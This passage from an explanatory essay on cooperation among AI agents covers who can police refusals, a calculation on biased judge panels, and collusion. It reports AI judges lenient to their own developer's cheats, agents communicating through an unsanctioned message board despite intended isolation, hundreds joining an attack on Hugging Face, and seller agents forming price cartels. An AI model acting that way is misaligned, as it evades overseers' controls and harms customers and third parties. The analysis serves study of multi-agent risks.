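- Marketplaces and orchestrators see most dealings and can exclude offenders, but some of them may belong to developers with agents of their own.
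- Payment companies see completed payments but not refusals.
- The Agentic AI Foundation oversees changes to the A2A standard, which does not give it power over how individual agents behave.
- Courts and regulators can penalise a company, but a dispute over one cent will not reach them. They are better suited to lasting patterns of discrimination.

A panel of judges from all the developers could be nearly neutral even if every judge is biased. Suppose the judges behave like the observers described earlier, who punish 80% of refusals when the victim belongs to their own group and 20% when it does not. With four equal developers, a randomly chosen judge comes from the victim's developer a quarter of the time, so judges punish 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 20% = 35% of refusals. If the penalty is 3 points and a refusal saves 1, this is just above the one third needed for deterrence. With five developers,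 judges punish 32% of refusals, which is too few to deter them.

A penalty of 4 points would solve this. Excluding judges made by the offender's developer would too, and it brings the figure for five developers back to 35%. AI judges will probably have some such bias, since several of the models Chen tested were more lenient towards cheats from their own group.

### Cooperation against the people whom agents serve

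More cooperation between agents is not always desirable. Hammond and colleagues treat collusion, in which agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as one of three main ways in which systems of many agents can fail. Cooperation can also defeat a safeguard. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board, although the company had meant to isolate them. It reports that some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

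The conditions that sustain cooperation between different developers' agents can also sustain collusion. If sellers' agents can read a complete record of one another's prices, they can identify and punish any seller that undercuts the rest. The inequality r × b > c includes only the agents' own gains and losses, so a price cartel can satisfy it while customers pay more. An operator could reduce this risk by publishing whether agents delivered what they promised while keeping their price offers private.
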